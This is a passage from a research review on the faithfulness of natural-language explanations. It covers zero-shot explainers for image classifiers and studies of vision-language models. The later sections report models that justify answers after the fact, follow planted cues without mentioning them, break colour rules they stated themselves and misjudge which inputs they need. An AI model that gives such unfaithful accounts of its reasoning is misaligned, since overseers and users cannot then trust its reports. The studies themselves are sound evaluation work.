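Human rationales contain no information about the model that an explainer is supposed to explain, so some researchers have replaced most or all of them with a signal from the model itself. In 2025, Sammani and Deligiannis steered a language model towards sentences that match a classifier's internal features. WeNLEX, by Rio-Torto and colleagues, turns each explanation into an image and compares the classifier's response to that image with its response to the original image. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which picks phrases by how much they would raise the classifier's score for its prediction.

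All three methods explain image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and none of the three papers applies its method to question answering. Extending them to that task is not trivial, because an answer also depends on the question. A signal that comes only from image features cannot reveal that a model answered "tennis" because of the word "sport" in the question.

### Sentences that match the image's features

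Sammani and Deligiannis illustrate their method with a photograph of a leatherback turtle that a classifier labels "volcano". A heatmap can show at most that the classifier relied on the main object. Their method explains the label with "fire burning on the volcano lava flows, a bright red glow erupts".

The classifier turns the photograph into a list of features, $f$, and has a list of weights, $w_c$, for each of its 1,000 classes. It predicts the class with the largest product $f \cdot w_c$. Features and weights have the same format, so any text converted into that format can be compared with the image.

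1. A text encoder that has never been trained on images turns the phrase "an image of a volcano" into a list of numbers. A small network learns to convert this list into the classifier's weights for "volcano", and does the same for the other 999 class names. This takes about ten seconds.
2. GPT-2 begins a sentence and proposes 512 possible next words. The small network converts each of the 512 partial sentences into the classifier's format, and the method calculates its cosine similarity with $f$.
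3. GPT-2's own parameters stay fixed. The method adjusts a few extra vectors, called a prefix, so that GPT-2 gives more probability to the words with high similarity. It then adds the most probable word and moves on to the next.
4. After 20 rounds there are 20 complete sentences. CLIP scores how well each one matches the photograph, and the method keeps the best.

If $\hat{w}_c$ is the small network's output for class $c$, its training loss is

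$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \left(1 - \cos(\hat{w}_c, w_c)\right)$$

The method is called "zero-shot" because it needs no example explanations at all. It is slow, taking about 35 seconds per sentence.

Sammani and Deligiannis infer from the turtle's explanation that the classifier mistook a red glow for lava and so isn't robust to changes in colour. They may well be right, but the explanation is weak evidence for this. The classifier predicted "volcano" because $f$ matched the weights for "volcano" better than those for any other class. The small network has learned to convert text about volcanoes into something close to those weights. Words such as "lava" should therefore get a high similarity after almost any "volcano" prediction, even if the shape of the turtle's shell had misled the classifier. Correcting the colours in the photograph and running the classifier again would distinguish between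 these two causes, but the paper doesn't report this test.

#### How well the conversion works

The small network learns from only 1,000 class names, and then has to convert whole sentences. To test it on new text, Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 classes and had it predict the weights for the other 100. With these predicted weights, ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) correctly labelled 33.3% of the images from the new classes when choosing from all 1,000 classes. An earlier method reached 13.0%. But the result varies widely between classifiers, and for ConvNeXt-Tiny it was only 2.8%. For a classifier like that, the similarity between a new sentence and the image's features probably doesn't mean much.

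The method also tends to describe whatever is in the picture. For a pill bottle, it mentioned "a teaspoon of garlic powder in the spice jar", which Sammani and Deligiannis trace to jars in the background. They also use the procedure to caption ordinary photographs, and although the classifier never learned from captions, the procedure outperforms earlier zero-shot captioning methods on three of four metrics. But a good caption includes things that had no effect on the prediction, and the procedure doesn't remove them.

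#### Comparison with supervised explainers

Sammani and Deligiannis compared their explanations with those of four supervised explainers, two versions each of NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, on the test set of ImageNetX. They avoided BLEU and similar metrics, since a zero-shot sentence has little reason to share words with a reference. They used the following scores instead:

- The CLIP score measures how well the sentence matches the image.
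- For LPIPS, an image generator (Stable Diffusion) draws a picture from the sentence, and another network measures how different it looks from the original. Lower is better.
- The feature cosine compares the explained classifier's features for the original image with its features for the generated picture.

The table shows the best result among the four supervised explainers next to the zero-shot result.

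| Classifier | CLIP score, supervised → zero-shot | LPIPS, supervised → zero-shot | Feature cosine, supervised → zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.53 → 30.56 | 0.716 → 0.706 | 0.710 → 0.708 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.53 → 30.92 | 0.717 → 0.710 | 0.450 → 0.425 |
| DINOv2-B | 28.53 → 30.15 | 0.716 → 0.712 | 0.362 → 0.314 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 28.53 → 30.04 | 0.715 → 0.716 | 0.440 → 0.372 |

The zero-shot method has a clearly higher CLIP score than the supervised explainers, but unlike them, it used that score to choose its sentence from 20 candidates. The differences in LPIPS are tiny.

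Only the feature cosine involves the classifier that the sentences are supposed to explain, and on that measure the zero-shot method scored lower than at least one supervised explainer for all nine classifiers in the paper. The supervised explainers' CLIP scores are the same for every classifier because they had no access to the classifiers and wrote the same sentences each time. If sentences written without access to a classifier can get the highest feature cosine, that score does not measure faithfulness to the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis object that a cosine compares only the direction of two lists of numbers and is therefore a poor measure of shared meaning. The objection is fair, but their own method uses a cosine to choose every word.

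The closest thing to a direct test uses short descriptions, such as "large, triangular fins" for a shark. Sammani and Deligiannis picked the descriptions closest to the features and added them to the class names before predicting the weights. ResNet-50's accuracy with the predicted weights rose from 63.4% to 73.7%. The descriptions evidently contain useful information about the classes, but the higher accuracy doesn't show that the fins in a particular photograph led the classifier to answer "great white shark".

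### Turning the explanation back into an image

WeNLEX explains a classifier that checks each chest X-ray for several conditions. Rio-Torto and colleagues considered the zero-shot method unsuitable for this task because it cannot handle several labels at once and might not work with so few classes.

They propose that a faithful explanation should contain enough information to reproduce the classifier's response. Suppose the classifier detects a partly collapsed lung and fluid in the lungs. The explainer receives the classifier's features, its full list of predictions and the name of one diagnosis, and produces an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents a sentence. It does the same for the other diagnosis. An image generator then turns each embedding into a greyscale picture, and the classifier processes both pictures. Training combines three losses.

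The reconstruction loss compares the classifier's features for the original X-ray $x$ with the average of its features for the generated pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}} = \left\| \phi(x) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(G(e_i)) \right\|_2$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_m$ are the embeddings of the explanations, $G$ is the image generator and $\phi$ gives the classifier's features. The average is needed because the original X-ray's features reflect all the diagnoses together.

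The classification loss penalizes generated pictures when the classifier's diagnosis of them differs from the diagnosis being explained. The diagnosis being explained is the classifier's own prediction, even when it is wrong, so the explainer also learns to explain the classifier's errors.

Neither of these losses requires the explanation to sound like a radiologist. The plausibility loss does this by comparing the generated embeddings with those of a few explanations by clinicians, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

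$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(e, e')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(e, r)]$$

In this formula, $e$ and $e'$ are generated embeddings, $r$ and $r'$ are clinicians' embeddings, and $k$ is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term penalises the explainer for writing the same thing every time, and the last rewards it for writing explanations that resemble the clinicians'. A generated explanation doesn't have to match the clinician's explanation of the same X-ray. Rio-Torto and colleagues also tried an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated explanations from real ones, but the explainer then wrote nearly the same sentence for every case with the same diagnosis.

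Five one-sentence explanations for each of seven diagnoses were enough, a total of 35 instead of the 35,600 in the training set. Using 10 or 20 per diagnosis made little difference, but two made the generated explanations more repetitive. However, the text components had already learned medical language from a large collection of other radiology reports.

#### Results

Rio-Torto and colleagues compared WeNLEX with their earlier explainer, which they had trained on a clinician's explanation for every example. They measured faithfulness with a masking test and an evidence score. In the masking test, CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, located the region that an explanation referred to, and they covered that region to check whether the classifier's prediction changed. The evidence score (an F1 score out of 100) measured whether the explanation mentioned the evidence that the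 classifier had detected, such as a lung opacity. They also tested simulatability by having CheXagent predict the classifier's output from the explanation.

| | Supervised | WeNLEX, plausibility loss only | WeNLEX, all losses | WeNLEX, all losses, classifier trained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by masking | 97.63% | 91.95% | 91.48% | 95.65% |
| Evidence score | 10.37 | 7.60 | 9.40 | 10.61 |
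| Guessed from the explanation | 89.97% | 86.89% | 90.46% | 91.21% |
| Guessed from the X-ray and explanation | 88.26% | 89.21% | 88.82% | 86.91% |
| Classifier's AUC | 64.08 | 65.13 | 65.13 | 67.34 |

The supervised explainer did best on the masking test, although its training did not specifically encourage faithfulness. Masking also changed the classifier's score for the diagnosis much more with this explainer (0.565) than with WeNLEX using all losses and a fixed classifier (0.333). The comparison is imperfect because the supervised explainer came with a different classifier, which may have been more sensitive to masking.

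The two middle columns are more informative because they concern the same fixed classifier. Adding the reconstruction and classification losses, which are meant to make WeNLEX faithful, barely changed the masking result. A rate above 90% is also hard to interpret because Rio-Torto and colleagues don't report how often covering a random region of the same size changes the prediction.

The evidence score rose from 7.60 to 9.40. However, it had a standard deviation of about 1.2 across three training runs with different random starting points, so part of the gain may be due to chance. All the scores are very low for a scale that goes up to 100.

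In the simulatability test, CheXagent correctly guessed 82.5% of the fixed classifier's predictions from the X-ray alone, 88.8% from the X-ray and the explanation, and 90.5% from the explanation alone. These results are good, but CheXagent may simply be copying the answer from the explanation, because explanations in this field often name the diagnosis (one describes a change in the lung that "could be either atelectasis or developing pneumonia"). A correction for leakage like that of Hase and colleagues would show how much the rest of the explanation helps.

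Training the classifier together with the explainer most clearly benefited the classifier, raising its AUC by 2.21 points to 67.34. AUC is the probability, as a percentage, that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 is chance. As Rio-Torto and colleagues argue, this gain counts against the common assumption that explainability must reduce performance, although the classifier is still weak.

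Changing the 35 sentences changes the style of the explanations. When GPT-4o rewrote them in everyday language, the explanations dropped from a college reading level to about a tenth-grade one. The masking result stayed at 91.4%, but CheXagent's success at guessing the prediction from the explanation fell to 64.4%. Rio-Torto and colleagues suggest that CheXagent could still recognise the locations in the simplified sentences but no longer the diagnoses.

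### Measuring a phrase's influence on the prediction

In FaithTrace, Yamauchi and colleagues criticize methods that choose text by its similarity to an image. They argue that this similarity is only correlational, because it captures what fits the picture rather than what drives the prediction. For a photograph of a brambling, a small orange and black bird, with seeds on the ground, two similarity-based methods chose phrases like "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which would suit many birds. FaithTrace chose "orange mottled plumage".

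One of those two methods was TEXTER, an earlier attempt at the same problem by the same researchers (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*). TEXTER finds the few internal features that contributed most to a prediction, generates a "concept image" that strongly activates them, and looks for phrases similar to that image. For a photograph of a cat, an older method that uses the whole image produced "cushions", while TEXTER produced "whisker spots". But TEXTER still chooses its phrases by similarity, and the concept image may contain things unrelated to the decision.

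FaithTrace uses the classifier's score directly. Let $z$ be the classifier's features for an image and $g_c(z)$ its score for the predicted class $c$.

1. GPT-3.5 writes 100 short phrases that are typical of the class, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL writes 30 more after seeing the image.
2. A simple linear conversion $h$ turns the classifier's features into CLIP's format, so that CLIP can measure the similarity $s(h(z), t)$ between the image and any phrase $t$.
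3. The gradient of this similarity gives the direction in which the features would have to change to match the phrase better. For "orange plumage", this should be the direction of more orange plumage.
4. FaithTrace calculates how fast the class score rises when the features move in that direction, and outputs the phrases with the highest values.

In symbols, the direction and the influence score are

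$$v_t = \frac{\partial s(h(z), t)}{\partial z}, \qquad I_c(t) = \nabla g_c(z) \cdot \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

The second expression is a directional derivative, the slope of the class score along one particular direction.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from similarity. Suppose a classifier and CLIP both use only two features, orange plumage and seeds, and the classifier's score for "brambling" is $2 \times \text{orange} + 0.5 \times \text{seeds}$. A photograph with a lot of seed in it has the features $(1, 3)$. Its cosine with the phrase "birdseed" is 0.95 and with "orange plumage" only 0.32, so a similarity-based method would choose "birdseed". The influence scores are −1.74 for "birdseed" and 1.74 for "orange plumage", so FaithTrace would choose "orange plumage", which is right because the plumage contributed 2 points to the classifier's score and the seeds only 1.5.

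Yamauchi and colleagues tested FaithTrace on 1,000 images for each of five classifiers. The table gives the influence scores of the top phrase and how often that phrase had a negative score, meaning it pointed away from the prediction.

| How the phrase was chosen | Mean score, ResNet-50 | Negative, ResNet-50 | Negative, DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the 130 phrases | −0.041 | 85.5% | 78.7% |
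| Similarity to the whole image | 0.014 | 39.0% | 48.7% |
| Similarity to the concept image (TEXTER) | 0.031 | 25.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 4.2% |

They also moved the features by larger amounts, both towards and away from each phrase, and measured the classifier's confidence in its prediction relative to the next most likely class. FaithTrace's phrases again had the largest effects. On images that ResNet-50 had misclassified, 0.7% of FaithTrace's top three phrases had negative scores, compared with 18.3% of TEXTER's.

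In one of these errors, the classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron. The similarity-based methods produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior" as explanations, while FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat". Most training images of little blue herons show them in wetlands, so this diagnosis is plausible, and it gives someone debugging the classifier a first thing to check.

### Biases from outside models

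All three methods need another model to connect the classifier with language. That model has its own associations, so an explanation could reflect them instead of the classifier's.

Sammani and Deligiannis anticipate part of this objection. They could have trained a text encoder to match the classifier's features, as CLIP does for its own image encoder, but they argue that this would replace the weights $w_c$ and therefore change the predictions the method is supposed to explain. Their method instead learns to predict the existing weights, which leaves the classifier unchanged. This is a good reason for the first step of their method, but it doesn't apply to the last step, where CLIP picks the final sentence. They chose CLIP there because they wanted to evaluate the sentences with a model that had not helped generate them.

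But when the classifier has made a mistake, CLIP can favour the wrong sentence, because it prefers whichever one best describes the photograph. If the turtle photograph really has a red tint, CLIP would favour a candidate that mentions "a bright red glow" over one that mentions a mountain, even if the mountain had misled the classifier. Sammani and Deligiannis diagnosed a problem with colour from the red glow, but that detail may be in the explanation because of CLIP's preference. Publishing all 20 candidates would help to show whether it is.

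In WeNLEX, the image generator learns together with the explainer and receives each explanation as an embedding, which the system converts into words only after training. The two networks could therefore develop a private code, in which small differences between embeddings determine what the generator draws but disappear when the embedding becomes a sentence. The plausibility loss limits this by keeping the embeddings close to those of real explanations, but it doesn't rule it out. A simple test would be to convert the embedding into a sentence, encode that sentence again, and see whether the generator can still produce an image that the classifier treats like the original.

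The generated pictures don't have to look like X-rays. Rio-Torto and colleagues compare features instead of pixels because only the classifier's response matters to them. But classifiers can respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people, and a picture with such patterns would satisfy the losses without depicting what the sentence describes.

FaithTrace depends on CLIP to find the direction in the classifier's features that corresponds to a phrase such as "orange plumage". Yamauchi and colleagues reply that they use CLIP only to connect text with features, and then measure the influence in the classifier itself. To check the directions, they generated images whose features had moved a long way in a phrase's direction. The image for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feathery textures, and the image for "perched on rock" showed rocky ones. This is the right kind of check, although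 they show only a few examples.

FaithTrace's explanations also can't include anything missing from its 130 phrases. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL write phrases that a person would consider typical of the class or visible in the image, so they might never include a strange cue, such as a watermark in the corner of the training images. This is a milder form of the problem with human rationales.

Other recent methods differ in whether they use CLIP. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) describes one that uses it to filter 25 concepts for each class and to locate them in the image. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that instead converts a classifier's image features into the format of an ordinary text encoder. This removes CLIP's associations between images and text, but the text encoder still has its own associations.

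### Closeness, influence and contribution

The zero-shot method and WeNLEX both reward explanations for being close to the classifier's features, which can include details that played no part in the prediction. WeNLEX's reconstruction loss increases this risk because it uses features from an early stage of the classifier, long before the diagnosis. Rio-Torto and colleagues tried six stages, and none was clearly best. Their classification loss partly addresses the problem by requiring the explanation to lead to the same diagnosis, but an explanation can do that just by naming the diagnosis.

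FaithTrace's answer is better because it measures an effect on the score, but that effect is hypothetical. The influence score estimates what would happen if the image had more orange plumage, which can differ from how much the existing plumage contributed. In the brambling example, doubling the amount of seed changes the features to $(1, 6)$. The seeds now contribute 3 points and the plumage 2, so an accurate explanation would mention the seeds first. But the influence scores are −1.89 for "birdseed" and 1.89 for "orange plumage", so FaithTrace would still choose the plumage.

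"Birdseed" gets a negative score here even though seeds raise the score for "brambling". Making the features more similar to "birdseed" also makes them less similar to everything else in the image, including the plumage, which matters more. The effect is extreme with only two features, but a similar one may explain why random phrases had negative scores 85.5% of the time on ResNet-50, even though GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL had written them to fit the class.

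In a classifier such as ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the final features, so its gradient $\nabla g_c(z)$ is the same for every image. An image can affect the ranking only through the directions $v_t$ and the 30 phrases written for that image. So "wetland habitat" might rank highly for many images that the classifier labels as little blue herons, including some without a wetland.

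The CLIP-free method suggests how to measure contributions instead. It rebuilds the class score as a sum over concepts:

$$S_c = \sum_i (\tilde{f} \cdot c_i)(c_i \cdot u_c)$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the image's converted features, $c_i$ represents a concept and $u_c$ represents the class. Each term multiplies how strongly the concept appears in the image by how much it counts toward the class, so an absent concept contributes little. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the rebuilt classifier as preserving the original's basic reasoning. But the terms explain only the rebuilt classifier, and the original might weigh the same concepts differently.

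### Scores that favour the method being tested

Two of the three methods do best on a score that they also use to choose their explanations. The zero-shot method picks its sentence by CLIP score and then gets the best CLIP score. FaithTrace ranks all 130 phrases by influence and outputs the highest, so no other way of choosing from the same phrases could beat it on that score. Its negative rate of 3.6% on ResNet-50 means only that for 3.6% of the images, all 130 phrases had negative scores. The test with larger changes is hardly more independent, because it moves the features in the same directions.

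TEXTER shows how much the choice of score can matter. Yamauchi and colleagues criticise the scores in the zero-shot paper for measuring how well a text describes the image, and they compare explanations with TEXTER's own concept images instead. TEXTER beat the method that uses the whole image on these concept images, but the supplement to the 2025 version of *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* shows that it lost on the original images. Each method beat the other on the images it had used to choose its phrases. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, TEXTER's CLIP score was 0.238 against the other method's 0.231 on the concept images, and 0.311 against 0.317 on the originals.

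Yamauchi and colleagues reasonably defend their new score on the grounds that no widely accepted test exists. They point out that covering part of an image can't separate "snake body" from "scaly texture", because both phrases refer to the same pixels, and that some cues, such as the relation between two objects, can't be covered at all. The score was worth proposing, but it would be more convincing if they had also used it to rank explanations from a method with known reasons, or if they had replaced the wetland behind the jay and checked whether the classifier still predicted a heron.

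Of the three methods, only WeNLEX was tested mainly on scores that it did not optimise directly. Its masking test changes the actual X-ray and runs the classifier again, and the explainer trained on human rationales did better on that test.

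## Testing general vision-language models that explain their own answers

Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 explain their answers when asked. They have no separate explainer trained on one dataset of human rationales, so they won't necessarily pick up the templates in e-SNLI-VE or the standard sentences in VQA-X. But they learned to write from human text, where explanations give people's reasons rather than a model's. We need tests to find out whether their explanations are more faithful than those of trained explainers.

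### Explaining afterwards and reasoning first

A user can ask a model to explain its answer afterwards or to reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought). An explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, as with NLX-GPT. Reasoning written first can influence the answer, but the model can still answer from the image and question alone, as with S3C. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a direct shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

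### How much the image contributes

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, tested both kinds of explanation on four open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each. They used CC-SHAP, which compares what contributed to the answer with what contributed to the explanation. They also calculated how much of the total contribution came from the text, using the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each piece of the input:

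$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

The table gives the results for 100 questions from VQA.

| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explaining afterwards | Text share, reasoning first | CC-SHAP, explaining afterwards | CC-SHAP, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
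| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 0.43 | 0.34 |

All four models relied on the image more when explaining than when answering. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that hardly used the image to answer would use it to explain that answer. One possible reason is that the model justifies its answer after the fact. For example, it may answer "tennis" because of the word "sport" and then mention rackets it finds in the image.

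The text share is only weak evidence for this. In another task, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had to choose between a caption that fitted a photograph and one that didn't. It chose correctly all 100 times, although the image's share was only 4%. It could hardly have done that without the image, so a small share doesn't mean the image was unnecessary. An explanation also usually mentions more things than a one-word answer, so it needs more from the image even when it is faithful.

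Reasoning before answering didn't make the models more self-consistent, and it made most of them much less accurate. BakLLaVA's accuracy fell from 72% to 31%. mPLUG-Owl3, the newest and most accurate of the four, had the highest CC-SHAP scores and lost only two points of accuracy. On VALSE, a multiple-choice benchmark, its CC-SHAP score averaged 0.12 when it explained after answering, while the other three averaged slightly below zero. This suggests some progress, but the evidence comes from a single model from August 2024.

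Parcalabescu and Frank also tried tests that edit the question or the reasoning. On questions with free-form answers, many of these tests gave scores of 0% or 100%, because it is hard to decide automatically whether a reworded answer is a different answer. For example, BakLLaVA first answered that a horse was "on the sidewalk" and then, after an irrelevant phrase was inserted, at a "city intersection". Even a person can't tell whether the two answers refer to the same place. The main studies of cues use questions with fixed options, which avoid this problem.

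### Cues that go unmentioned

A cue is a hint that a researcher adds to an image or question to see whether the model follows and mentions it. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the correct option and one with the cue favouring the wrong one. If a model answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, the cue had probably changed its answer, so the model should mention the cue in its reasoning.

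The cues in the text were a hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The cues in the image were a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning of 12 models by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned the cue but set it aside, or did not mention it.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason towards checkable answers, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, acknowledged cues far more often than the others, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models acknowledged image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object.

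Some of the reasoning contradicts itself. In one example, a model writes that a refrigerator "appears smaller and more distant" than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. A reader could notice this and distrust the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using such reversals as a warning sign, but the reversals were less common with image cues, where a warning would be most useful.

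#### Backgrounds and gender

They also tested two associations that models may learn from ordinary training data. In Waterbirds, the model classifies birds as water birds or land birds, and the background can suggest the wrong answer. In CelebA, it classifies celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in this dataset, so gender can act as a cue. The table shows results for two of the strongest models in the study.

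| Model and dataset | Accuracy when the cue helps | Accuracy when the cue misleads | Reasoning that relies on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Waterbirds | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| o4-mini, CelebA (gender) | 93% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Waterbirds | 97% | 90% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CelebA (gender) | 92% | 87% | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the last figure ranged from 41% to 94% for backgrounds and never exceeded 1% for gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. A lake in the background is a sensible clue to a bird's species, but a person's gender is a poor clue to their hair colour.

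The accuracy gaps on CelebA are small, however, and they come from comparing different photographs. Gender may have affected only a few of the answers, in which case most explanations that omit it do so correctly. On Waterbirds, by contrast, o4-mini may sometimes have cited the background for answers it would have given anyway. It attributed its answers to the background 87% of the time, although a misleading background lowered its accuracy by only 11 points.

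### More disclosure and more errors

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can mention cues more often without being harder to mislead. In the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw computer-generated scenes of coloured polygons and answered questions such as what colour the eight-sided one was. The test used 50 scenes for which the model chose the correct colour when there was no cue.

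In one condition, marks in the image indicated a wrong option, and in the other, a text hint indicated the same one. Each of the 50 scenes falls into one row of the table per condition.

| Outcome | Image cue only | Image and text cues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer and mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Chose the endorsed wrong answer and mentioned no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Avoided it and mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
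| Avoided it and mentioned no cue | 3 | 1 |

With the image cue alone, the model chose the endorsed wrong answer $4 + 40 = 44$ times and avoided it in six scenes. With both cues, it chose that answer $43 + 6 = 49$ times and avoided it in one scene. Silent errors, those whose explanation mentioned no cue, fell from 40 to 6. Counting only silent errors would therefore show an 85% improvement, even though the model chose the wrong answer more often.

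The number of silent errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that mention no cue:

$$44 \times \tfrac{40}{44} = 40, \qquad 49 \times \tfrac{6}{49} = 6$$

If the share had stayed at $40/44$, or 91%, the number of silent errors would have risen to about 45, so the whole fall in that number is due to more mentions.

The explanations also mostly mentioned the new cue, the text hint, but they still rarely mentioned the marks. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 explanations mentioned only the text hint, three only the marks, five both and six neither. So the marks went unmentioned in 41 of 49 errors, compared with 40 of 44 before. A single score for "mentions a cue" would hide this difference between the text hint and the marks.

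Asking for more disclosure didn't reliably help either. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, silent errors on 40 polygon scenes fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the endorsed wrong answer 39 times. On 65 photographs with recoloured objects, the same instructions raised the silent error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

#### How far the result extends

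Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern on the polygons. With the added text hint, Qwen3.5-9B's errors rose from 8 to 24 of 48 scenes, while its silent errors fell from 2 to 0. Gemma3-4B's silent errors rose instead, from 7 to 11 of 18. On the recoloured photographs, both kinds of error rose for all four models in the study.

The increase from 44 to 49 is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 2 to 18 percentage points, which widens to include zero after correcting for the study's 24 comparisons. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also chose to focus on this comparison after collecting the data. The fall in silent errors is much clearer, and the argument depends only on that fall and on errors not falling to match. This doesn't show that mentioning a cue makes a model more likely to follow it, since a second cue is stronger and easier to mention.

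They ran smaller tests on three newer commercial models, again with misleading cues in both the image and the text.

| Model | Task | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Of these, mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| gpt-6-luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
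| claude-haiku-5-5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| claude-haiku-5-5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

None of these models is its developer's most capable, and the samples are too small to rank them. But the results show that the problem persists in current models and that one model can behave very differently from task to task. gpt-6-luna ignored the cues on recoloured photographs, but on questions about art style and visual similarity it followed them 19 times without once mentioning them.

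### Rules that models state and then break

A model can also explain its answers by stating a general rule. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much of an object must be a certain colour for them to call it that colour. They also showed the models line drawings with a known percentage coloured in, and asked what colour the object was. A model that states a threshold of 50% follows its rule if it calls a 30% red apple "white" and a 60% red apple "red".

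GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a well-known colour. In one case, it gave a threshold of 50%, described the apple as "predominantly white" and answered "red". For abstract shapes, which have no usual colour, models' answers followed their rules more often. With the amount of visible colour held equal, the gap in rule-following between shapes and objects in their usual colours was 25 percentage points for GPT-5, 32 for Qwen3.5-9B and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. When a drawing contained no colour at all, four of the five models still named one in 15% to 25% of cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

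This resembles the old shortcut of answering "yellow" for every banana. Under the stated rule, the model would measure the colour in the picture, but its answer comes partly from what it knows about apples. Some of the rules are also unstable. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold rose from about 30% for uncoloured objects to over 60% for fully coloured ones, so it seems to have adapted the rule to each picture.

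The paper's subtitle seems to overstate how well people follow their rules compared with the models. The 173 participants did not follow their stated thresholds very closely. Those who had to give a threshold at the start chose 60% on average, but began naming the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. Earlier research put that error at 10% to 20%, which probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-5 also overestimates coloured areas, so the same explanation might apply to it. Overestimation can't explain why GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 break their rules, because they estimate the areas accurately. A more convincing contrast with the models is that people judged apples and abstract shapes in the same way.

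### What models state about the inputs they need

Many explanations imply that one input decided the answer. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested such claims by removing inputs. They gave a film's plot summary and poster to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for the film's genres. They also asked which genres the models would have named from the summary alone and from the poster alone. The researchers then gave the models each input alone.

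| Which input alone leads to the same genres | According to the models | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 48.8% | 25.5% |
| Only the poster | 8.3% | 16.9% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 14.3% | 38.0% |

According to the models' explanations, a single input would have been enough for 86% of films, but it was enough for only 62%. Asking a model to explain itself can change its answers, which could cause part of this gap. Javadov and colleagues checked for this effect and report the smaller of the gaps they found.

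In a second test, the models received only one input and had to predict the answer they would give with both. In the median case, a model predicted that its answer would change for 9.6% of films, but restoring the missing input changed it for 70.1%. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answer changed in the other two. The comparison was strict, since adding "comedy" to a list of genres counted as a change, but under a looser comparison the answer still changed for 62.9% of films.

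These predictions probably make the models look worse than they are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the poster will leave the genres unchanged and a 5% chance of each of 14 other answers. A model's best single guess is then its current answer, even though that answer will probably change. The instructions also told the models that repeating their answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this sentence from the instructions for two of the models, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

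The models also had to state whether their input was sufficient, which is a fairer question. When a model called it insufficient, restoring the missing input changed its answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. But among the films whose answer changed, models had given this warning for a median of only 13.9%. A user can take such a warning seriously but can't infer much from its absence.

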